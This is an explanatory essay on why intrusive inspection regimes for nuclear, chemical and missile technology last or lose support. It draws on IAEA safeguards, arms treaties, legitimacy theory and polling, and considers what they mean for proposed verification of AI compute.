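# Why Intrusive Inspection Regimes for Dangerous Technology Last or Lose Public Support

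## How inspections and reporting duties control dangerous technology

A verification regime is the set of rules, bodies and tools that one party uses to check whether another is keeping to a limit. Governments have built such regimes for nuclear material, chemical weapons, long-range missiles, exports of sensitive goods and the movement of money. Some are based on treaties and rely on inspectors from abroad. Others are based on domestic law and require private firms to keep records, identify their customers and report to a government office. Researchers and some legislators now propose similar checks on the development of artificial intelligence (AI).

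These regimes have an uneven record. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, dates from 1957 and works in nearly every country. The last treaty under which American and Russian officers inspected each other's long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026, almost six years after the inspections stopped. Some inspection powers stay in a treaty for decades without being used. Each of these checks reveals something the inspected side would rather keep private, so a regime's survival depends on whether people accept it as well as on how reliably it detects cheating.

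### From a declaration to a response

Nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's checks on civilian nuclear material, show the full sequence most clearly. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the standard agreement between the IAEA and these states. The agreement's stated objective is to detect any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in time, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. Speed matters as much as accuracy because inspectors need to find a diversion before the state can build a bomb.

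Take a plant that makes reactor fuel from enriched uranium. The state first declares it: the layout of the building, the points where material enters and leaves, the quantity inside. The state keeps the accounts, and the IAEA tests them with measurements of its own. For this purpose the two sides divide the plant into "material balance areas", zones whose boundaries allow the operator to measure everything that crosses them. The book inventory of a zone is the last physical count, plus everything that has come in since, minus everything that has gone out. From time to time the operator counts again, and the agency works out

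material unaccounted for = book inventory − physical inventory.

The difference between the recorded and counted amounts is rarely exactly zero, because instruments have errors and some material sticks in the pipes. The agency therefore reports the difference with a margin of error. Suppose the books show 1,000 kilograms and the count finds 998. Measurement error could explain the gap if the measurements are accurate to within 3 kilograms, but the operator would have to account for it if they are accurate to within half a kilogram.

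Between inspections, cameras record what happens in a plant, and seals reveal whether anyone has opened a container. Inspectors then audit the records and weigh and sample the material. They cannot give every site equal attention. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), planners estimate how long a given state would need to complete each route to a weapon, and assign the most frequent checks to the short routes and the most sensitive material. For 2024, the IAEA reported more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites.

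Accounts of this kind cover only what a state has declared. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, traces a major strengthening of the rules to that failure. The main result was the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplement that binds states once it is in force. Under the protocol, a state also declares its uranium mines, its nuclear research, its manufacture of sensitive equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask for access at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already visiting. The protocol was in force for 144 states at the end of 2025, and the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* adds Guinea and Somalia in 2026. This wider access has let the agency conclude for 75 states that *all* nuclear material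 has stayed in peaceful use, whereas without the protocol it can conclude this only about the material a state declared.

Governments decide how to respond when the agency finds a problem. The agency's Director General reports to its 35-state Board of Governors, and the accused state gets a chance to explain. The Board can demand that the state act urgently and can report it to the United Nations Security Council, which has the power to impose sanctions. Under the standard agreement, the Board may act without proof that anyone diverted uranium. It need only find that the agency "is not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place, so a state cannot escape a finding by keeping inspectors out.

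Inspectors in Iran detected a problem but had no means of their own to keep their access. In 2019 and 2020, while Iran was provisionally applying the Additional Protocol, inspectors used it to visit three undeclared sites and found man-made uranium particles at all of them. The IAEA then spent years asking Iran to explain the particles. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month, and UN sanctions returned in September. In a February 2026 letter quoted in IAEA (2026), Iran called the normal implementation of safeguards "legally untenable". By June 2026, according to the European Union, the agency still could not verify the highly enriched uranium that Iran had earlier declared.

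### The tools, and the treaties and offices that use them

The United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other from a distance before they let inspectors in. The arms treaties of the 1970s relied on each state's own satellites, radars and other sensors, which the treaties called "national technical means", and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. Satellites can find missile silos but can't see inside factories.

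The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It also introduced continuous monitoring, in which inspectors are stationed permanently at a single site. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and watched every truck leaving it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

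New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads each that were ready for use. It relied on data exchanges and up to 18 inspection visits a year, with no permanent monitoring at missile factories. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, suggest that the expense of continuous monitoring and greater trust between the two sides may explain why the treaty did without it. Inspections paused during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine.

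Inspecting each other is practical for two states but difficult when a treaty has nearly two hundred members. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties and found that two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. In treaties with many members, 47 per cent of the mechanisms used inspectors from an institution. They also argue that findings from a neutral body are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

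The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons outright and has 193 members. Its inspection body is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Members declared about 72,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and 97 production facilities, according to India's national authority for the convention, the NACWC. In 2023, the OPCW confirmed that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed. Its inspectors also make routine visits to ordinary chemical plants that handle substances of concern, to check whether declarations are accurate. The American Chemical Society calls these inspections cooperative events.

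A member that suspects another of violating the convention may demand a challenge inspection at short notice, and the target has no right to refuse. The target must give access and make every reasonable effort to show its compliance, but it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. For instance, it can cover equipment, log off its computers or ask the inspectors to pick a few rooms at random. These negotiated limits are called managed access, and the Additional Protocol provides for them too. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no member had requested a challenge inspection since the convention entered into force.

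Syria shows that evidence can disappear when an inspection is delayed. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, but OPCW investigations later proved that it had kept using chemical weapons, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute for peace research. The government that replaced the Assad regime has promised full cooperation, but the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) lists 19 of 26 gaps in Syria's declarations as still open. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW and the Syrian government postponed the visit because the area was unsafe. When a team arrived in late January 2026, the cylinders were gone. They had reportedly been moved to a scrapyard five weeks earlier.

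Some controls require private firms to do the checking. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a firm to identify its customers and often to report suspicious ones to the state. Banks are the familiar example, and the law commonly forbids them to tell a customer about a report. Exporters of sensitive goods have comparable duties. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods with both civilian and military uses need an export licence, and for which destinations and buyers. Its officers also visit some foreign buyers to check that the goods are at the declared location. In October 2022, BIS began to require licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China.

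### Why proposals for AI look at chips and data centres

According to Baker, nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium because weapon-usable material is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain, and because both elements are rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to trace. The nearest equivalent in AI is compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Most compute comes from specialised chips, which are physical objects and so harder to move unnoticed than software and data, which can cross a border in seconds and leave little trace. A handful of firms make the best chips, and the largest training runs need many thousands of them at once, in data centres with conspicuous power lines and cooling plants.

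Most proposals therefore begin with the hardware. Some would require firms to tell a government who is using large amounts of compute and for what (compute reporting). Others would confirm where an exported chip is (location verification) or check what a data centre has been computing without exposing the model or the data (workload verification).

Such rules need a way to separate a frontier laboratory from a university department. A training-compute threshold does this by fixing a number of arithmetic operations above which a duty applies. For a language model, engineers estimate the total as

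training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments of its training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the 10²⁵ at which the European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumed a general-purpose model to carry "systemic risk", and below the 10²⁶ that California chose for its frontier AI law of 2025. The hardware gives the same figure by another road. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about 104 days over that training run. An inspector who knows the number of chips, their speed and the dates can thus put a ceiling on what the owner trained, without seeing the model at all.

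The comparison with uranium has limits. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that a cluster of chips can train a medical model one month and a cyberweapon the next, and a count of operations does not distinguish the two. Better algorithms also reach the same ability with less compute, so Baker would have regulators update the threshold accordingly.

### Whose acceptance a regime needs

Legitimacy, the belief that a power is rightly held and rightly used, has to take hold among three audiences.

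The inspected party comes first because it controls access. It may be a government, a company or a bank's customer, and even when it cannot lawfully refuse, it can delay, litigate or hide things. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) says states fear that AI inspections would let rivals exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, while companies fear that competitors would learn the insights behind their advantage.

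The public pays for the inspectors and elects the governments that renew or repeal their powers. Under a customer-identification rule, members of the public are also checked themselves. Most people never see an inspection's findings, so they have to judge the regime by what they hear about its successes and abuses.

The other members, the states or firms under the same limit, comply partly because they trust the regime to reveal anyone who does not. A check too lenient to convince them fails even if the inspected party is content with it. Members also have to act on what inspectors find, and sometimes inspectors cannot look until members act. In March 2026 the head of the OPCW called the allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war a serious concern, but reminded members that his staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative". No state had yet sent him a sufficiently substantiated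 request.

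## What it means for an inspection regime to be legitimate and durable

A state or company that believes inspectors have a right to be on its premises will let them in without being forced. This idea of legitimacy goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, located a regime's legitimacy in the beliefs of the people living under it. Legitimacy in this sense is easy to measure with polls, but it does not explain why people who accepted a power for years may suddenly reject it.

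Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, looked for the explanation in the grounds people have for cooperating. On his account a power is legitimate to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. Those who hold the power acquired it, and use it, according to established rules.
2. Beliefs that both sides share justify those rules, including some idea of a common interest.
3. Those subject to the power have consented through their actions, for instance by voting or signing an agreement.

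A power can fail on any of these, and GSDRC's *Alternative understandings of legitimacy* lists Beetham's names for the failures: breaking the rules is illegitimacy, a gap between the rules and people's beliefs is a legitimacy deficit, and the withdrawal of consent is de-legitimation. A state publicly consents to an arms treaty by ratifying it, and Russia publicly withdrew its consent to New START by suspending it. Consent is harder to identify under domestic law. Bank customers never agreed to the rule that makes banks report suspicious transfers, and the nearest thing to consent is a vote for the legislators who passed it.

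An inspection regime can be legitimate without being popular, since people put up with many checks they dislike, such as airport security. Legality alone doesn't make a regime legitimate, because it meets only the first condition. Legitimacy also differs from effectiveness. Inspectors with an accepted right of entry can still miss a weapons programme, as in Iraq. They can also find suspicious material and then see the government contest the legal basis of their work, as in Iran.

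How inspectors behave affects whether people accept their decisions. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and the courts, and 804 of them again a year later. Those who thought officials had treated them fairly were more willing to accept a decision and keep respecting the authorities, even when the decision went against them. By fairness they meant a chance to give their side, a neutral official, polite treatment and honest motives. The IAEA partly meets this description by hearing an accused state before its Board acts. But Tyler's respondents were individuals dealing with a police officer or a judge. A government accused of building a bomb has far more at stake, so his finding probably applies better to laboratory staff and bank customers than to states.

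### When nobody objects because nobody knows

Definitions of legitimacy that rely on what people believe are hard to apply to secret powers. From 2006 until a leak in 2013, the US National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under secret court orders. The public did not object because it did not know about the programme. Anyone who took that silence for acceptance would have called the programme legitimate until the leak.

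Beetham, by contrast, argues that the British electoral system had lost legitimacy before anyone publicly said so. Its results had drifted away from the votes people cast in a society that believed in representation, and an opponent could already exploit this gap between the rules and people's beliefs. The same reasoning applies to the bulk collection of phone records. Citizens could not consent to a programme the government hid from them, and few had a chance to judge whether its rules fitted their beliefs. Congress ended the collection two years after the leak.

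Inspectors can keep some secrets, such as the date of their next visit or a factory's data, as long as the law that lets them in is public. A useful test of any secret arrangement is whether it would survive if the people affected learned of it.

### In force, in use and able to detect

Durability can mean that a regime remains in force as law, that inspectors still use it, or that it can still catch a violation. A regime can meet some of these conditions for years without meeting the others. New START stayed in force after its inspections had stopped, and the IAEA's checks in Iraq were in force and in use but could not detect the weapons programme.

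A treaty's years in force are a particularly poor guide to whether its inspection regime is legitimate and durable. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, with extra weight for the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. The four highest scores were 59 for START I, the predecessor of New START, 57 for New START, 54 for the INF Treaty and 49 for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. None of the four still operates. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19 and the Antarctic Treaty 17, and both have been in force for more than fifty years.

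This does not prove that strict inspection shortens a treaty's life. Three of the four strictest treaties were between Washington and Moscow, and Wan and colleagues attribute their strictness to the two sides' equal desire and ability to demand it from each other. A treaty between two rivals collapses when their relations do, whatever its inspection rules. Still, members have little reason to leave a treaty that reveals almost nothing about them, so its long life is weak evidence that they comply.

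### A power that no one has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection, which no member has requested, is a test case for all three senses. Inspectors do carry out other kinds of inspection, including 229 in 2024 (OPCW, 2025). The threat of a surprise visit may deter cheating so well that no member needs to request one, or members may suspect each other and still choose not to ask.

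States have been reluctant to request challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, noted that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention without requesting an inspection, and that Cuba had accused the United States. He expected any decision to request one to be affected by the politics of the moment, the need to protect intelligence sources, and the risk that the target would demand an inspection in return. An American official he quotes said that some members treated a request as an abuse of political power. Blocking a request takes three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council, so the convention's voting rule is not the obstacle.

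Syria offered the clearest occasion for a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one after the chemical attack on Douma in April 2018. Instead, the coalition launched airstrikes a week after the attack.

Members have also found other ways to investigate. Over the past decade the OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom, under mandates that avoid the formal accusation built into a challenge inspection. These missions do part of the work that the drafters intended for challenge inspections. But many of them depend on an invitation, or on a political majority for a new mandate, whereas a challenge inspection is meant for a government that wants to keep inspectors out.

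It is uncertain whether a challenge inspection could still detect anything. The OPCW does train for them, and in the year to mid-2025 eleven new inspectors qualified and others practised with live chemical agents. But 51 of the 193 members had not named the airport or border crossing where a team should enter, and 107 had given no information about the radio frequencies it could use. Several countries have held trial inspections. Those that Tucker reviewed used teams of about ten people, but the imaginary chemical complex in his workshop's exercise needed thirty.

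The challenge inspection is therefore durable on paper, but its value as a deterrent is doubtful. No member has requested one in nearly three decades, even after proven chemical attacks by a member, which suggests to any government planning to cheat that a request is very unlikely. The same fear came up at Tucker's workshop in 2002, when some officials and analysts thought that an unused power would soon lose its credibility. Masterson (2021), of the Arms Control Association, was still urging members to set a precedent by using it. The first request would also test the power's legitimacy, because members consented to challenge inspections by joining the convention but have never had to show that they agree on when one is justified.

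### How a policy gains or loses supporters

The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) that policies reshape the politics around them. A policy gives some people money, jobs or skills that they will defend, and others plan on it staying. American old-age pensions are the standard example, since they created a large group of retired voters with a reason to oppose cuts.

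Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows several American reforms in the years after they passed. Airline deregulation lasted because Congress abolished the agency that had controlled fares and the airlines rebuilt their routes and finances around competition, so there was soon no old system to return to. The tax reform of 1986 closed loopholes to pay for lower rates, but it left in place the lobbies that wanted loopholes and the committees that could grant them, and Congress was soon adding new loopholes.

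Policies can also destroy their own support. In *When Policies Undo Themselves* (2015), Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver described how this can happen. A policy may impose unforeseen losses on groups able to organise. Politicians may benefit from publicising those losses, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. New alternatives may also make the old policy easier to abandon.

Both processes are visible in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, recalls that almost a third of members' initial declarations were still missing at the end of 1999, often because governments lacked the staff, knowledge or laws to prepare them. The OPCW avoided calling such failures non-compliance and helped members draft legislation and set up national offices. Trapp, who worked at the OPCW for 13 years, thinks this slow approach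 gave members a sense of ownership and a long-term commitment to the treaty. It also left many governments with officials whose jobs involve carrying out the treaty. The challenge inspection gained no such constituency, and the special missions gave members the kind of alternative that Jacobs and Weaver had in mind.

Another handicap is that the burden of inspection falls on a few people who notice it. In 2024 an average OPCW inspection of a chemical plant took about eleven inspector-days, and a manager who lends staff to escort the team knows how much of their time it took. The benefit, an attack that did not happen, is spread over potential victims whom nobody can name. Inspectors would also report finding nothing whether the regime deterred all cheating or missed all of it.

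For 26 years, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could point to the weapons its inspectors watched being destroyed. The last declared stockpiles were destroyed in 2023, and only 13 per cent of inspections in 2024 concerned chemical weapons, while the rest took place at industrial sites. The OPCW now has to justify its budget mainly by the absence of violations.

### What people tell pollsters

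The oldest international evidence comes from "inspection by the people", a proposal in *Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958). Melman reasoned that a secret missile programme would need thousands of workers, any one of whom could expose it. He wanted a disarmament treaty to require citizens to report violations to an international inspectorate by ordinary post. The inspectorate would regularly mail itself test letters to check whether a government was intercepting the mail.

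George Gallup's polling institute and its partners asked national samples in six countries three questions. The first was about "a world-wide organization which would make sure, by regular inspection" that no country, including the United States and Russia, was making nuclear bombs or missiles. The second was about "making it each person's duty to report" secret attempts to build such weapons. The third was whether respondents would report someone they knew was making forbidden weapons in their own country.

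| Country | Favoured inspection | Favoured a duty to report | Would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| Great Britain | 72% | 54% | 50% |
| France | 85% | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 92% | 86% | 73% |
| India | 78% | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 91% | 80% | 83% |

In every country polled except the United States, fewer people promised that they would report than favoured inspection, and in Britain and France the gap was 22 points. People were less willing to take part than to support inspection by others. The figures do not show how many people wanted the ban without the inspectors, because the pollsters asked about both in one question.

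Melman warned against reading the answers as a forecast, though he thought half as many informers as they suggested would be plenty. Portnoy (1971) was less hopeful. In *Arms Control Procedure*, he found that politicians and academics had since almost completely ignored the idea of citizens reporting their own government. He considered people's willingness to do so the hardest condition to meet, and expected citizens forced to choose between a treaty and their rulers to do nothing.

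Recent American polls on AI find broad support for limits. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 people whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI, and 65 per cent chose "too little". When it asked 1,320 people in June and July, 68 per cent did, including 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) found similar support for more regulation across the parties in December 2025. In a March 2026 Ipsos poll cited by the campaign group Public Citizen (2026), 66 per cent agreed that AI development needs to slow down.

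Oversight of AI is also popular. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, 89 per cent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80 per cent would let the federal government block a risky one. In a June poll of 1,007 likely voters by AIPI, a think tank concerned with AI risks, 76 per cent of Democrats, 64 per cent of Republicans and 63 per cent of independents supported a "formal review process" before release, the Miami Herald reported.

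Reviewing a finished model is less intrusive than a search. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who would work inside laboratories and data centres, question employees and examine the hardware by hand. None of the poll questions above mentions this kind of inspection, so the large majorities for limits do not show that most people support searches.

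Support would probably carry over best when the people being searched are somebody else. Few respondents work in an AI laboratory, and many distrust the industry. In Verasight's sample, 43 per cent thought industry-drafted rules mainly serve the companies, while 9 per cent thought they mainly protect the public. A rule that made ordinary customers identify themselves, or required employees to inform on their employers, would be closer to the personal duty that put off many Europeans in 1958. Opinion can also change quickly when a burden falls on people's own area. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply*, opposition to a new data centre in the respondent's own area rose 12 points in a few months of 2026, while views on regulating AI hardly changed.

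## Intrusiveness and the secrets an inspection exposes

Intrusiveness is how much a check reveals or disrupts beyond what inspectors need to judge compliance. An inspector who comes to count missiles can also see where the guards stand, and may learn about weapons that no treaty covers. This gives governments a reason to resist inspection that few poll respondents share. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that intrusiveness is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons.

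### How much openness a deal can bear

Their argument has four premises:

1. Arming is expensive, so some deal would leave both rivals better off than an arms race.
2. A state can make its own cheating visible by opening its territory to the other side.
3. The same access may reveal weaknesses that would help the other side in a war or an arms race.
4. The other side cannot bind itself to ignore what it has learned.

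For a deal to work, inspections must therefore be thorough enough that cheating is not worthwhile (the transparency requirement). They must also reveal little enough of military value that the inspecting side would rather keep the deal than exploit what it learns (the security requirement). Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements, and the deal fails even though both governments want one.

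A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this happens. Let *m* be the probability that inspectors detect cheating. Cheating brings a government 30, whether or not inspectors catch it, and getting caught costs it 100. It has nothing to gain from cheating if

100*m* ≥ 30, so *m* must be at least 0.3.

Suppose the deal is worth 20 to the inspected government, and exposure costs it 50*m*, because more thorough inspections reveal more secrets. It will accept inspections as long as

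50*m* ≤ 20, so *m* can be at most 0.4.

Any detection probability between 0.3 and 0.4 satisfies both sides. The range depends on how much exposure costs:

| Cost of exposure | Highest *m* the inspected side accepts | Workable range |
|---|---|---|
| 40*m* | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 50*m* | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| 80*m* | 0.25 | none |

The range closes at a cost of about 67*m*, above which the inspected government rejects the deal even if it does not intend to cheat.

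The published model is a repeated game between a state that might arm and a state that might respond. Its transparency requirement is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the surplus the two sides gain from a deal. *W* is what the cheater could expect from a conflict once it has the weapon, *V* is what it gets if the deal collapses, *k* is the cost of the effort, and δ, a number below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. A weapon that is quick to build or decisive in war needs closer monitoring. A limit of zero warheads also needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden warheads matter more when the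 other side has none.

In the simplified version, exposure simply harms the inspected side. In the full model, the danger is that the inspecting side will use what it has seen to attack or build up its own forces. The inspected side foresees this and refuses inspections. If inspections revealed only compliance, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting the weapon, because the inspected side could always allow more inspection without harming itself.

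### Battleships, missile factories and palaces

The great powers limited battleships between the world wars but failed to limit armies and air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to what spies could see. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and France insisted on inspections before it would accept limits on land or air forces. Britain refused. Its admirals feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had run, and one minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against Germany, and ministers worried that the French would stop believing the promise if they learned of the shortages.

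The INF Treaty, which banned medium-range missiles, had the opposite outcome. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials later concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, since it would have let Soviet inspectors into American weapons plants. In the second round, negotiators narrowed the demand to one production site on each side. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, the banned SS-20 missile had the same first stage as the permitted SS-25. American engineers devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals were resisting inspection mostly to hide waste and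 incompetence.

Iraq is the most disputed case. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations sent inspectors to dismantle Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden them. That office also guarded Saddam, and the United States was trying to overthrow him, partly with the help of spies among the inspectors. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

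The recordings are good evidence of what Iraq feared, at least after 1996. Before then, Iraq was hiding parts of its weapons programmes, which came to light only when Saddam's son-in-law defected. Coe and Vaynman also say that the war would not have happened without this fear, but they assume that Washington would have left Saddam in power once it was satisfied about the weapons.

They also calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. This figure measures the size of those races, not the share that a better inspection method could have prevented. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, puts the political question of when adversaries negotiate at all before the technical one. The secrets at stake matter only if the adversaries want a deal.

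### When civilian and military uses look alike

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that how much an inspection exposes depends on two properties of the technology. The first is how easily an observer can tell its military version from its civilian one, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely armies and industries use it, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors will come across. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapon technologies by these properties, counting some twice because the technologies changed over time.

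| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships, tanks: deals that rely on spying or restricted visits |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material, chemical weapons: deals with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology: almost no deals |

Close inspection proved tolerable at nuclear plants. The same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants. They did not raise concerns about the country's wider defences, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

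By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armed forces and companies had come to depend on satellites. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet side repeatedly asked for it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States said the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify that. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures needed to verify such a ban could create "an unacceptable risk".

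The two studies disagree about why the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks succeeded a few years after the 1964 talks on freezing long-range missile numbers failed. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit changes in the rockets. Missiles moved into underground silos, and space rockets grew larger and stayed on well-known launch pads. A 1971 American intelligence estimate attributed the new clarity to these differences. Because the satellites and the rockets changed within the same few years, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

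Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian versions look alike. Of the five cases they place there, only biotechnology produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has no inspection system. The pattern is clear, but the researchers classified the cases themselves and some categories are small. Only two cases count as both easy to tell apart and narrow in use.

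Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone as well. A military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, and governments will be reluctant to show code that many other systems share. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead, since others can observe the effects, but accept that a response would then come only after the harm.

### Three inspections or seven

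In 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect an underground explosion but could not always tell it from an earthquake, so the Western side wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The governments argued for five years over how many visits to allow.

The American figure began as a sampling rule, which the chief American negotiator, Dean (1963), described in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* as one inspection for every five tremors that instruments could not identify. Soviet scientists counted at most 60 such tremors a year on their territory, which would have meant 12 inspections. American scientists counted more, and the United States would have asked for up to 20 inspections. The Soviet Union offered three in August 1960, according to Time's *world test ban chronology*. It withdrew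 the offer in November 1961, saying the West wanted to send in "NATO spies".

A misunderstanding in late 1962 made matters worse. Dean discussed numbers with the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, and insisted afterwards that he had asked for eight to ten inspections. The Soviet side came away thinking Dean would accept two to four, according to the US State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy to accept the supposed offer, and Kennedy had to tell him there was none.

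By February 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven on-site inspections a year, while the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Dean thought a quota of two or three would in practice allow only one, because a government would always want to keep an inspection in reserve.

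The two sides also disagreed about what to discuss first. American terms that month limited each search to 500 square kilometres and left the Soviet Union to supply the helicopters and trucks, according to the Office of the Historian's *Todis 806 to Geneva, February 18*. United Nations records show that the American delegate in Geneva said the offer of seven inspections came with such arrangements. A delegate on the Soviet side complained that the West was discussing technical details to avoid settling the number.

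On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. Harriman, his American visitor, assured him that the inspectors would not spy, according to Harriman's report to Washington, *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. Khrushchev compared this assurance to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat. Khrushchev answered that the cat would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

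Khrushchev had more to hide than his test sites, and Burr and Montford quote his later admission that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Britain had much the same fear about its empty stores. Khrushchev's suspicion of inspection also had some basis, because President Eisenhower, Kennedy's predecessor, had valued it partly as a way of opening Soviet society to outside observers.

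Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, says that the figures of three and seven inspections were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. That is a fair description of the final figures, but the earlier American range of 12 to 20 was based on a count of tremors. Even then, no seismologist could say why the sample should be one in five.

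The governments avoided the dispute by narrowing the ban. The treaty they signed in August 1963 covered tests in the air, under water and in space. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, but underground testing then became routine.

### Managed access and the vote to stop an inspection

Thirty years later, the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention faced a similar problem with companies as well as armies. Few soldiers handle chemical weapons, but chemical plants are widespread, and Vaynman and Volpe note that industry pressed for limits on inspection to protect its trade secrets.

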